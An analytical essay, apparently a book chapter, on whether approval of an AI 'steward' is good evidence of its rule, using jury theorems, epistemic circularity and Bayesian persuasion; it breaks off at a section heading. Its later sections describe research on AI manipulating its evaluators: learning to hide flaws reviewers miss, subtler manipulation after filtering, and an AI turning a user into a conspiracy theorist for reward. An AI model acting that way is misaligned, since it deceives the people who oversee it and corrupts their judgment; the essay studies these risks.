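In 1785 the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority can be very reliable even if its members are not. His theorem covers questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains its two conditions. Every voter must have the same probability of being right, and that probability must be above one half. The voters must also be independent, so that knowing one voter is right doesn't change the probability that another is. If both conditions hold, the majority becomes more reliable as voters are added, and its probability of being right approaches 1.

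In *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, Estlund (1994) considers three voters who are each right two times in three. All three are right with probability 8/27. Exactly two are right with probability 12/27, because this can happen in three ways, each with probability 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3, or 4/27. The majority is therefore right with probability 20/27, or 74 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for a single voter. Large numbers can make up for very poor judgment. If each voter is right only 51 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of 250 is right 62 per cent of the time, and in a group of 10,000 it is right 98 per cent of the time.

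When equally competent judges vote independently, the strength of their evidence depends on the number of votes by which one side wins. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) considers 14 advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time. If they split 8 to 6, the majority is right with probability 84.5 per cent, the same as for two advisers who agree.

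The theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. Whether the steward keeps the dams safe is such a question. But if good rule consists partly in people approving of it, their approval helps determine whether the steward rules well, and the theorem doesn't apply to that part of good rule.

A secret ballot stops one person's vote from influencing another's, but people who watched the same misleading news report will still tend to make the same mistake, so their votes aren't independent.

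### A leader whom everyone sometimes copies

Philip Boland, Frank Proschan and Y. L. Tong introduced a simple model of this problem in 1989. Each voter copies a non-voting opinion leader with probability π and otherwise relies on her own judgment, which is right with probability p. The leader is a common influencer, a single source that affects many people's judgments, and π is its influence share.

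Suppose the leader is wrong. A voter can then be right only if she doesn't copy the leader, which has probability 1 − π, and also judges correctly, which has probability p. A large majority will be right only if the product of the two is above one half:

(1 − π)p > 1/2, which means π < 1 − 1/(2p).

At p = 0.6, the limit is 1 − 1/1.2, or one sixth. If voters copy the leader more often than that, a large electorate will almost always be wrong when the leader is wrong. More accurate voters can copy only somewhat more before this happens. The limit is 0.375 at p = 0.8, and even voters whose own judgment is perfect will fail if they copy a mistaken leader more than half the time.

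Jonas Karge, a researcher at TU Dresden, credits *Courts of many minds* (Spiekermann and Goodin, 2012) with finding the point at which the theorem breaks down. *To Lead or to be Led* (Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to questions with more than two answers and voters of unequal ability. It also gives a formula for how many voters are enough to guarantee a given level of reliability, however bad the leader is. For p = 0.6 and two possible answers, the formula gives these figures.

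| Influence share (π) | Each voter's chance of being right when the leader is wrong | Voters enough to guarantee a 95% reliable majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 150 |
| 0.10 | 54% | 937 |
| 0.15 | 51% | 14,979 |
| 0.17 or more | 50% or less | No number is enough |

Above the limit, a large majority is right exactly when the leader is right, so ten million voters are only as reliable as the leader.

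An influence share of one sixth is not extreme. The new Chinese textbooks' share was only about 0.08 on a typical question, but it exceeded one sixth on more than a quarter of the questions.

### Four judges out of millions

Statisticians usually describe dependence between votes as a correlation, which is 0 if the votes are unrelated and 1 if they always match. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) shows that if the leader is exactly as competent as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is π². This is because both voters copy the leader with probability π², and then they always agree. Otherwise, at least one of them uses her own judgment, and whether she is right doesn't depend on whether the other is.

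If π is 0.5, the correlation is 0.25. The standard formula for the effective number of voters is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the actual number of voters and ρ is the correlation between each pair. The share of correct votes varies by chance as much as it would with that many independent voters. At a correlation of 0.25, ten voters count as about 3.1 independent voters and a hundred count as about 3.9. The effective number stays below 4 however many people vote.

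The ceiling is 1/π², so it depends heavily on how much people copy. It is 100 judges at π = 0.1 and about 1.2 at π = 0.9.

Even four independent votes is too high an estimate if an observer learns only which side won. With p = 0.6 and π = 0.5, the rate of copying is well above the limit of one sixth, so the majority in a large group is right only when the leader is, which is 60 per cent of the time. A majority of just three independent voters would be right 65 per cent of the time.

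### A steward that always recommends approval

The leader in Boland's opinion-leader model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, but a steward might recommend approval of itself no matter how it ruled. The calculations here extend the model to that case and are not a published result.

Suppose a citizen follows the steward's recommendation with probability π and otherwise judges for herself. If p is 0.6 and π is 0.5, approval is:

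- under good rule, π + (1 − π)p = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80 per cent
- under bad rule, π + (1 − π)(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70 per cent

The votes are still independent given how well the steward rules. In Karge's model, votes move together because the copiers follow a leader whose opinion varies, but this steward's opinion never varies. An observer who already knows that the steward rules badly can't learn from one citizen's approval whether the next citizen will approve.

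The competence condition fails, but only under bad rule, when the correct verdict is disapproval and each citizen has only a 30 per cent chance of reaching it. Adding voters then makes the wrong result more certain. A large referendum on keeping the steward would almost certainly pass under either good or bad rule, so its passing would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.

The size of the majority can still be very informative. In a poll of 1,000 citizens, about 800 would approve under good rule and about 700 under bad, and chance would rarely move either figure by more than 30. An observer who knew both p and π could easily tell good rule from bad. The steward's influence makes each answer less informative, but the observer can make up for this by asking about three times as many people. The ceiling of four judges does not apply here, because the observer can calculate how much the influence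 raises approval and allow for it.

Disapproval also keeps its full value as evidence. Only citizens who judge for themselves say no, so 20 per cent of all citizens say no under good rule and 30 per cent under bad rule. The ratio for a no is therefore two-thirds, the same as if the steward influenced nobody, whereas the ratio for a yes falls from 1.5 to 1.14. This wouldn't hold if the steward also encouraged some people to complain, or frightened its critics into saying yes.

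### Easy and hard problems

A steward can mislead everyone without recommending anything, since it also controls much of what people know. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, explain how such shared causes affect the jury theorem. In one of their examples, jurors are more lenient when the weather is sunny. Even if we already know that the defendant is innocent, one juror's vote to acquit is evidence that the sun was shining, and so that the next juror will acquit too. Their votes become independent only once we also take the weather into account.

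Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore treat votes as independent given both the truth and everything that influences more than one voter. This assumption is much more realistic, but it makes it harder to assume that voters are competent. When the shared evidence is misleading, as when every witness lies or a pregnancy test gives a false negative, even people who are usually right are likely to be wrong. In their revised theorem, each problem is either easy, meaning most people are likely to be right, or hard, meaning most are likely to be wrong. As the group grows, its chance of being right approaches the share of problems that are easy.

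If the steward always recommends approval and π is above the limit, the majority approves whether the steward rules well or badly, so it is right only when the steward happens to rule well. An observer who thought before the referendum that good and bad rule were equally likely should therefore think the same afterwards.

The floods could have the same effect. If everyone heard about them from the steward, and its account left out the warning it had ignored, every citizen would face a hard problem at once. People could discuss the floods for weeks without anyone mentioning the warning, because none of them would know about it.

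### When nobody knows the influence share

The observer who could tell 80 per cent from 70 per cent had to know π, which he can't learn from the poll. If the steward rules well and π is only 0.25, approval is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6, which is also 70 per cent. A 70 per cent result could therefore mean a bad steward with a lot of influence or a good steward with less. Polling every adult in the country wouldn't help, because a bigger sample only removes chance errors and expected approval is exactly 70 per cent in both cases.

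The same problem arises at every level of approval from 60 per cent up. The table shows how much influence would explain each result if p is again 0.6.

| Approval in the poll | Influence share if the steward rules well | Influence share if it rules badly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Impossible | 0.17 |
| 60% | 0 | 0.33 |
| 70% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Higher approval makes the problem worse because the two explanations get closer together. At 90 per cent approval, the observer would have to know whether the steward decides three-quarters of people's opinions or five-sixths of them. He may not know p either. A good steward with no influence would also get 70 per cent approval if citizens judged correctly 70 per cent of the time.

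Suppose he knows that p is 0.6 but has no idea about π, so he treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Approval is then equally likely to fall anywhere from 60 to 100 per cent under good rule, and anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent under bad rule. These ranges span 40 and 60 points, so any particular result above 60 per cent is 60/40, or 1.5, times as likely under good rule. A yes from one uninfluenced citizen has the same likelihood ratio. Even a poll of ten million people with 95 per cent approval would therefore give him no more evidence than a yes from one person the steward had never influenced.

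It could be worse, because a bad steward has more reason to influence people. If he thinks a bad steward's influence share would always be at least 0.5, approval under a bad steward must fall between 70 and 100 per cent, a range of only 30 points. The ratio for a result in that range is then 0.75, so approval of 90 per cent counts slightly against the steward.

But even a rough estimate of π would help a great deal. If he knew that π was between 0.4 and 0.6, a good steward's approval would be between 76 and 84 per cent, and a bad steward's between 64 and 76 per cent. These ranges meet only at 76 per cent, so he could nearly always tell from a large poll whether the steward was good or bad. He would need to get the estimate from outside the poll, for example from judges the steward had not influenced.

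### Deference that helps

Estlund argues that deferring to a good leader can make voters more competent while leaving them independent of one another. In his example, the leader is right 80 per cent of the time. Two voters who would each be right 55 per cent of the time on their own are each right 60 per cent of the time when they defer somewhat to the leader.

| | Leader right | Leader wrong |
|---|---|---|
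| Both voters right | 26% | 10% |
| Only one voter right | 48% | 0% |
| Neither voter right | 6% | 10% |

Both voters are right 36 per cent of the time in total, which is 60 per cent of 60 per cent, as independence requires.

Estlund finds that voters have to add some wisdom of their own for this to work. He gives the example of a reader who votes with the *New York Times* editorials seven times in ten. If she picks the three disagreements no better than at random, her votes and those of other readers who do the same will generally not be independent. She does better if she can recognize the paper's blind spots or notice when commercial pressure has affected its opinion. A citizen who could tell when the steward's advice was self-serving would have the same kind of skill.

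In this example, though, the two voters are always right together or wrong together when the leader is wrong. When the leader is right, they disagree more often than chance would predict, and the two tendencies happen to cancel out. Estlund admits it is hard to imagine what would produce this in a real election. He offers a second example meant to avoid the problem, but it still relies on a little of the same balancing. When the leader is wrong, each voter is right half the time, but both are right 23.75 per cent of the time instead of the 25 per cent expected by chance.

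Two voters can balance each other in this way, but a large electorate can't. If the voters have nothing in common except the leader, each of them in the example is right 62.5 per cent of the time when the leader is right and 50 per cent of the time when the leader is wrong. With 101 voters, deferring raises the majority's chance of being right from about 84 to 90 per cent. With 1,001 voters, it lowers that chance from 99.9 to 90 per cent, because the majority has only an even chance of being right when the leader is wrong. Deference may well make majority decisions more reliable in a committee but less reliable in a nation.

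*Are good leaders truly good?* (2023) similarly concludes that the jury theorem can fail because a leader's opinions are reliable. A possible reason is that voters rely more on a leader who is usually right, and so share more of that leader's mistakes.

All these benefits depend on a leader whose opinion changes with the facts. If a steward recommended its own dismissal whenever it had ruled badly, citizens might judge it better by listening to it. But if it always recommends approval, following that recommendation can only make a citizen's verdict less informative.

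### Several advisers who agree

A citizen who distrusted the steward's assistant could consult several other AI systems. Sasahara and colleagues study how such a panel looks to someone who can't check the answer. A unanimous panel looks the same whether all its members are right or all are wrong, so how reassuring it is depends on how often each happens.

Suppose five advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time. If they are independent, all five are wrong together about once in 412 questions, and a unanimous answer is right 98.6 per cent of the time. Now suppose each copies a common source half the time, and that the source is also right 70 per cent of the time. All five are then wrong together about once in 29 questions, and a unanimous answer is right only 90 per cent of the time. Each adviser is as accurate as before, so testing them one at a time wouldn't reveal this loss of reliability.

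A lack of disagreement can reveal that advisers are not independent. Independent advisers who sometimes make mistakes should disagree fairly often. If 20 such advisers are each right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two advisers will dissent about 61 per cent of the time. Sasahara and colleagues call a shortage of such splits a "dissent deficit", and treat it as evidence of dependence only after allowing for easy questions and for advisers of unequal ability.

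Many people may agree about a government because the question is easy to judge. Salvadorans can see for themselves whether their street has become safer, so many of them could approve of Bukele independently and for the same good reason. It is much harder for citizens to see whether a steward has inspected its dams. If citizens judging such matters on their own were right only 60 per cent of the time, but 90 per cent of them said the steward had inspected its dams, that agreement would suggest that most of them had got the answer from the same place.

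## Whether a source can be checked with information it supplies

If most citizens heard from the steward that it had inspected its dams, asking more citizens won't show whether it did. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone who buys several copies of the same morning paper to make sure that what it says is true, although the copies would match even if it were false.

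Citizens could easily end up checking a steward's information against other information from the same steward. A careful citizen might check a dam inspection report against the maintenance log, the log against the engineers' invoices, and the invoices against the budget. If the steward supplied all four documents, the citizen has still relied on only one source.

### Alston's track-record argument

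In 1986 the philosopher William Alston used the term epistemic circularity for relying on a source to establish that the same source is reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes his main example, which concerns the senses. You look at a wall, believe that it is white, and note that the belief is true. After doing the same with thousands of other beliefs, you find that nearly all of them were true and conclude that your senses are reliable. But you used those same senses to check the beliefs, as when you looked at the wall to find out that it was white.

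The argument isn't circular in the ordinary logical sense, because it doesn't assume its conclusion as a premise. But if someone kept questioning the premises, you would eventually have to appeal to the reliability of your senses.

Alston thought that such an argument could still justify its conclusion. He accepted a form of reliabilism, on which a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer doesn't know that the process is reliable. If your senses are reliable, your beliefs about the wall are justified, and so is your conclusion. But he saw that if gazing into a crystal ball were reliable, someone could use it in the same way to show that it had a good record. We usually ask about reliability because we want to know which sources to trust, and we can't learn that from this kind of argument.

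### Roxanne's petrol gauge

Jonathan Vogel illustrated the problem in 2000 with a driver called Roxanne, whose petrol gauge is reliable, though she has no reason to think so. In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum gives her reasoning on a day when the tank is full.

1. The gauge reads "full".
2. So the tank is full.
3. So the gauge is right this time.

She does this every day, whatever the gauge reads. After many days she concludes that the gauge has always been right, and therefore that it is reliable. If reliabilism is true, she seems to have good reason for every step, but she has never checked the fuel level without using the gauge.

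Titelbaum shows that the problem arises even without an inference from many days of readings to a general rule. Suppose Roxanne already knows that the gauge is either reliable or never right. A single reading would then be enough for her to "prove" that it is reliable.

A citizen could do the same with the steward's annual reports. She reads that the average wait for an operation fell to six weeks, believes it, and records the report as correct. After twenty years she has counted twenty reports as correct without ever asking a patient how long he waited.

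Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that reliabilism shares this problem with every theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they know that it is reliable. They can then use that knowledge to conclude that the source is reliable, which Cohen called the problem of easy knowledge. Requiring people to establish a source's reliability first would prevent this, but they would need a second source to do that, and a third to establish the reliability of the second, so they could never get started.

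In *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (2013), David James Barnett argues there is nothing especially bad about asking a source about itself. In his view, if you have no reason to think a source is reliable, you shouldn't trust it about anything. In his example, a visitor comes to an island where knights always answer correctly, knaves always answer incorrectly, and fools answer at random. The visitor asks a man whether he is a knight, and the man says yes.

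If the three types are equally common, a yes is weak evidence that the man is a knight. Every knight and every knave would say yes, but only half the fools would, so the probability that he is a knight rises from 33 to 40 per cent. The visitor would learn more by asking whether two plus two is four. No knave would say yes to that question, so a yes would raise the probability to 67 per cent.

Questions with known answers would help test a steward too, but less than they do on the island, where a knave has to lie every time. A bad steward could tell the truth about everything citizens can check, such as which day a clinic opens, and lie only about the dams.

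### Investigations that can't go badly

Titelbaum argues that Roxanne's mistake is conducting what he calls a no-lose investigation. An investigation of a claim is no-lose if three conditions hold.

1. The investigator has no justification for the claim at the start.
2. She knows in advance that the investigation won't give her justification for denying it.
3. She knows in advance that if the claim is true, the investigation will give her justification for believing it.

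Titelbaum argues that a correct theory of justification can't allow this, except in odd cases such as those involving memory loss. The argument rests on the old idea that an inquiry can't support a claim it couldn't have counted against.

He illustrates this with a king who has heard from an unreliable source that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to talk about his conquests, telling true stories if he has had many and making up convincing ones if he has not. The king then hears an evening of impressive stories, all of which happen to be true. He still has no better reason to believe the rumour than before, because his order meant he would hear such stories whether or not it was true.

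Whether a check is a proper test depends on what the investigator knows beforehand. Someone who drills for oil where there is oil is bound to find it, but her drilling is still a proper test because she doesn't know the oil is there.

Suppose the steward sets up an inquiry into last year's floods and chooses which documents the inquiry sees. If citizens can predict that the inquiry will clear the steward whatever happened, they learn nothing from that finding. Even a steward that did nothing wrong therefore can't use the inquiry to clear its name.

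### Repeating and confirming

Other people's agreement can sometimes help citizens check a source without relying on information it supplies. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, explains when, starting with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as accurate as the guru, but their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own word.

Suppose the steward announces that the dams are safe and a newspaper agrees. The likelihood ratio for the two statements together is the ratio for the steward's announcement multiplied by a second ratio:

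P(newspaper agrees, given the announcement and safe dams) ÷ P(newspaper agrees, given the announcement and unsafe dams).

If the newspaper prints 80 per cent of the steward's announcements whether they are true or false, this second ratio is 0.8/0.8, or 1, and its agreement adds no evidence. Goldman calls such a source a non-discriminating reflector. A newspaper that printed only 40 per cent of announcements would be just as useless if it printed true and false ones equally often. But if it printed 80 per cent of the true ones and 40 per cent of the false ones, a reader who saw an announcement in it should double the odds that the announcement was true.

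Goldman describes two ways a second opinion can carry this extra weight. The newspaper could bypass the steward by sending a reporter to the dam. Or it could examine the steward's reasons closely enough that it would probably find a flaw if the dams were unsafe.

Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. How often the principle applies is open to doubt. A novice rarely knows that someone's followers are undiscriminating, and the followers may have chosen their guru because he had often been right. In that case, the size of his following is some evidence for what he says. A large following would be little evidence for what the steward says if it ran the only assistant, because nobody would have chosen it over another.

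Coady does think that the principle points towards something true, and uses economists' work on information cascades to explain it. Suppose people decide one after another whether to believe the steward about the floods. Each has a hint of her own that is right 60 per cent of the time, sees what the others decided, and follows her own hint if the evidence is evenly balanced. If the first two believe the steward, the third should too, even if her hint points the other way, because two hints outweigh one. Everyone after her is in the same position. They are all reasoning well, but only the first two decisions carry any information, so a million believers provide no more evidence than two, a combined likelihood ratio of 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25.

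Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013 and denied that dependent opinions are worthless. Zach Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, illustrates her argument with a logic exam. Anna, Beth and Chad are about equally good at logic. Anna gives one answer, Beth gives another, and Chad copies Beth. Lackey argues that the value of Chad's agreement depends on how he copied. If he checked Beth's working first, his agreement is worth something. Even if he only considered whether Beth was reliable, his decision to copy her is some evidence that she is. If he copied blindly, he was irrational, which is enough to explain why his answer doesn't count.

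Zach Barnett replies with a case in which nobody is irrational. Dawn tells male chickens from female ones by how they move their heads. Millions of other people judge by how the chickens strut, and both methods are right 90 per cent of the time. Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male. If everyone applies their method perfectly, the chicken is equally likely to be male or female, because the millions were bound to agree. On Barnett's account, an opinion adds no evidence if you could have predicted it with certainty from one you had already heard.

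This seems right and is compatible with most of what Lackey says, since nobody could be certain in advance that Chad's check would succeed. It also implies a danger in the steward's schools. If they taught everyone to judge a government by its hospital waiting times, then even if millions of people applied the lesson carefully and honestly, their agreement would provide about as much evidence as one person's opinion.

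Lackey's argument also depends on people being able to check a source. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (*Confirmation Bias*, 2026) recruited 106 freelancers to judge 48 two-choice questions on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Participants saw answers from GPT-4, a model from 2023, and could research them online. They became more confident in the answers after researching them, even when they were wrong.

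Half of the participants also received questions the model had written to guide their research into its answers, but these produced no overall benefit. The model wasn't trying to deceive anyone, and the participants had access to the whole internet, which a steward's citizens might not have. The result applies only to simple forms of checking on hard subjects, but it suggests that when a citizen says she looked into the steward's claim, her checking may have added less than she thinks.

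### The senses can't be checked from outside either

Nobody can completely avoid circularity, even though it looks like a defect. You can check your eyes with your hands, but then you are relying on touch. You can't test memory without remembering the results, or test reasoning without reasoning.

The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid mocked attempts to use reason to prove that reason is reliable, and compared them to finding out whether a man is honest by asking him. He still trusted our faculties, because he thought their reliability was a first principle, known directly by common sense. Critics reply that we would then have to rely on common sense to know that common sense is reliable.

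Ernest Sosa's defence distinguishes two kinds of knowledge. A person with good eyes knows that a wall is white even if she has never thought about eyesight. Sosa calls this animal knowledge. As she learns how eyes work and when they fail, her beliefs come to support one another, and she gains reflective knowledge. She learned much of this by using her eyes, but Sosa doesn't think the circle is vicious. Cohen and James Van Cleve object that Sosa's account leaves it just as easy to learn that a source is reliable, because the steps are the same. Van Cleve nevertheless thinks we have to accept easy knowledge, because the alternative is to know nothing.

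Alston, Sosa and Reid all deny that circularity alone makes it unreasonable to trust a source. Alston was never fully at ease with this, and Lynch and Silva argue that his view has more serious drawbacks than he realised. But if circularity always made trust unreasonable, people would have to stop trusting their senses as well as the steward.

### Perception or a witness

How much this defence helps depends on whether the steward is more like a person's eyesight or a witness in court. The comparison with eyesight has some merit. A woman who grew up under the steward learned from it where other countries are, what antibiotics do and how to read a graph. If she doubted all of this at once, she would have nothing left to reason with. Wittgenstein wrote that some propositions have to stay fixed if we are to investigate anything, like the hinges on which a door turns, and many of the propositions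 she holds fixed came from the steward.

But she doesn't depend on the steward for everything, the way she depends on her senses. She can see water in her kitchen, and can ask her neighbour how long he waited for an operation. Checking the steward is circular only if she has no other sources of information, or doesn't use the ones she has.

Using the senses to check the senses can also reveal errors. In a 1999 book, Goldman pointed out that if vision were randomly unreliable, it would produce many inconsistent beliefs and people would notice. A straight stick looks bent in water but feels straight. Unlike eyes, a steward may have a motive to be believed, and it could hide its mistakes by making sure that the maintenance log matched the invoices.

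Checking a source's statements against one another can still expose dishonesty. Auditors sometimes catch a company by finding that its own accounts don't add up. If an honest steward's records would pass such a check 99 per cent of the time and a dishonest one's only half the time, passing has a likelihood ratio of about 2 in favour of honesty. If the dishonest steward is careful enough to pass 98 per cent of the time, the ratio falls to 1.01. The check therefore works best against incompetent liars, and a dishonest system able to run a country would probably be good at lying.

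The steward seems much closer to a witness than to eyesight, and Reid thought it ridiculous to ask a witness whether he is honest. But a steward could become more like eyesight by leaving people with fewer alternatives. Alston once defended trusting our basic sources on the practical ground that we could replace them "only with extreme difficulty if at all". He later dropped this argument, and accepting it for a steward would be dangerous, because the steward could strengthen the argument by closing every other news service.

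### A steward bound by a disclosure rule

A witness with an interest in the outcome can still provide evidence if something limits what he can say. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow worked out how much evidence such a witness can provide. Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses how to investigate, but has to report the result truthfully to a judge who knows how he investigated.

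Suppose people think there is a 0.3 probability that a steward rules well, and will approve of it if that probability reaches 0.5. Before anyone knows how things will turn out, the steward publicly commits to a policy for issuing reports. If it rules well, it will always issue a favourable report. If it rules badly, it will issue a favourable report with probability 3/7, and otherwise admit that it has ruled badly.

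A favourable report then appears with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. The steward rules well in half of those cases, so people who see a favourable report put the probability that it rules well at 0.5, just enough for them to approve. The steward therefore wins approval 60 per cent of the time, even though people think it rules well only 30 per cent of the time and nobody has been misled about the reporting rule.

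| Chance of a favourable report under bad rule | Chance of a favourable report overall | Probability of good rule after a favourable report | Chance that people approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| 1/4 | 48% | 63% | 48% |
| 3/7 | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| 1/2 | 65% | 46% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 30% | 0% |

The steward can't do better than 60 per cent. People's confidence after a report has to average out to their confidence before it, so it can rise to 0.5 only if it sometimes falls below the initial 0.3. Here it rises to 0.5 with probability 0.6 and falls to zero with probability 0.4, which averages 0.3. For the same reason, a no-lose investigation, which would raise people's confidence without any risk of lowering it, is impossible.

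A favourable report under the 3/7 rule is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 7/3. But the reports don't help people judge the steward correctly more often. Without any report, people would never approve and would be right 70 per cent of the time. With the reports, they rightly approve 30 per cent of the time and rightly disapprove 40 per cent of the time, which is again 70 per cent, so only the steward benefits from the information.

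This would be worse if the steward could also influence what people believed beforehand. If its schools raised the starting probability from 0.3 to 0.4, it could issue favourable reports two-thirds of the time under bad rule and still win approval 80 per cent of the time overall. The likelihood ratio of a favourable report would fall to 1.5.

All of this assumes that the steward keeps to its reporting rule. Once it has governed badly, though, it would prefer to issue a favourable report. If people expect that, they ignore its reports and never approve, so the steward gains from being bound to the rule. If they wrongly believe it is bound, they always approve and are right only 30 per cent of the time. They can't settle this by asking the steward whether it kept its promise, but they can count its unfavourable reports. If it reported separately on ten unrelated departments, each with the same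 starting probability, the chance of ten favourable reports under the 3/7 rule would be only about 0.6 per cent.

People usually have to infer a source's rule from its behaviour. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Suppose that both groups studied equally good drugs and that the nonprofit reports were always right. Then company-funded reports avoided an unfavourable conclusion for about 87 per cent of the bad drugs, so avoiding one has a likelihood ratio of only 1.15 in favour of the drug being good. Companies may have funded research on more promising drugs, in which case this estimate is too harsh on their reports. Readers could make the comparison only because nonprofits had also funded research.

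### Correcting a verdict for what people believed

An observer who can't stop the steward from misleading people might still be able to correct their verdicts afterwards. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes this for the human feedback that companies use to train AI. In an early experiment, people watched a simulated robot hand on video and rewarded it for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. Their feedback matched what they mistakenly believed the hand had done, so someone who knew their belief could conclude that they wanted the hand to grasp the ball.

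In the mathematical version, each thing an AI does has features, and a person assigns each feature a fixed value. Her feedback is the sum of the values of the features she believes are present, while the true score is the sum for the features that are actually present.

One of Lang and Forré's examples concerns a reviewer of computer code. Suppose he gives 2 points for code that works and takes off 5 for a security hole. He gives one program 2 points because he misses its hole, and another −3 because he notices its hole. The difference shows that he takes off 5 points for a hole, so an observer who knows about the hole he missed can correct the first score to −3. But if he had missed the hole in every program, nobody could tell from his scores what he thinks of holes, and an AI trained on those scores might even learn to add holes.

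Citizens' verdicts on the floods could work the same way. Suppose one town gives the steward 8 out of 10 for its flood response because residents think nobody saw the flood coming. Another town, which had a similar flood and response, gives it 3 because residents know the steward ignored a warning. If the two towns have the same values, the first town's verdict should also be about 3.

To make this correction, the observer has to know what people in each town believed and whether there really was a warning. He can't rely on the steward to tell him about the warning. He also needs at least one town that found out that the steward ignored a warning. If the steward hid every warning it ignored, he could never learn from approval how much people mind.

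Lang and Forré accept that nobody can describe a person's beliefs exactly, but they show theoretically that a rougher model can be enough if it can represent everything the true one can. They suggest building it from a large AI model, which may well work for reviewers of code. But the steward's own assistant would have the most information about what citizens believe, and an observer who used it would be relying on the steward to correct for the steward's influence.

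The method also takes people's values as fixed. Like Sumner's information condition, it can't help if the steward's schools have taught people to expect very little, because the observer would find no false belief to correct.

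## Whether an AI can be built with no incentive to shape its judges

Designers could try to build a steward that gains nothing by influencing people's verdicts, rather than correcting those verdicts afterwards. They could penalise manipulation during training, but this works only on manipulation that someone notices. When Marcus Williams and colleagues used AI judges to filter manipulative conversations out of a chatbot's training data, the chatbot sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

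Other researchers have tried to remove the AI's incentive to manipulate its judges. Most of their work concerns reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by giving it a numerical reward for what it does. The reward is supposed to represent what people want, and designers usually assume that what people want doesn't change.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the standard model, an AI acts, the world changes, and a fixed rule scores the result. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop the assumption that the rule is fixed. Their model adds the state of mind of the person scoring the AI, which includes any preference, belief or emotion that affects her scores. An action can change her state of mind as well as the world, so she may score the same action differently before and after the change.

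In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, so he scores the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. If leaving him alone scores zero, the totals are as follows.

| Number of steps | Total if the AI leaves Bob alone | Total if it shows him a theory at every step |
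|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 0 | 800 |

An AI that plans at least three steps ahead therefore does best by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and he will sincerely approve of it afterwards.

Asking Bob doesn't settle whether this is good for him, because the original Bob never wants to see the theories, even if he would come to like them, while the altered Bob always wants to see them. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, meaning that no course of action is best according to every state of mind the person could reach.

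Most people would side with the original Bob, but the scores don't support that choice. A health lesson that annoys people at first but that they value from then on, much like the programme Nussbaum described in Andhra Pradesh, could produce the same scores. An AI with only the scores couldn't tell the two cases apart.

### Eight answers to whose evaluation counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an AI whose actions can change how people evaluate it.

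| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | It rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to everything that happened | It rewards influence even more, because earlier objections don't count |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It freezes old preferences and can still reward changing them |
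| Natural shifts reward | The person's as it would have developed without the AI | It gives up on the AI helping people to improve their preferences, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI must leave the development of her preferences unchanged | It often recommends inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | It ignores delayed harm and makes the AI less capable |
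| Privileged reward | That of whichever version of the person the designers consider correct | The designers have to choose, and it can still reward influence |
| ParetoUD | That of every version the person could become, each of whom must find the AI at least as good as inaction | Inaction may be the only option that qualifies |

AI companies already use objectives like some of these. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time resemble the first, and training chatbots on ratings people give after reading a reply resembles the second. Under final reward, manipulating Bob can increase the reward even in a single step, because Bob gives the score after he has changed. A steward rewarded for its approval rating after twenty years would have the same incentive.

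Under initial reward, a steward can still change a person's preferences, even though it gets no credit for satisfying wants it created. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though by then he scores every step at −10.

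Initial reward also depends heavily on when someone records the preferences. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist then, the AI will try to keep him one, even if he begins to have doubts. A steward that took over from a government with a powerful propaganda ministry could spend decades preserving the preferences the ministry had instilled.

ParetoUD avoids these problems by requiring every possible version of Bob to find the AI at least as good as inaction, so the AI has to leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if nothing an AI could do in some setting would be unambiguously good, people should ask whether to build it at all. That is reasonable advice about a chatbot, but a government affects people even when it does nothing, since closing the schools would also change what children grew up to want.

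All eight comparisons assume that the AI knows exactly how people evaluate things and how their evaluations will change, so better information about citizens wouldn't solve the problem.

### Planning less far ahead

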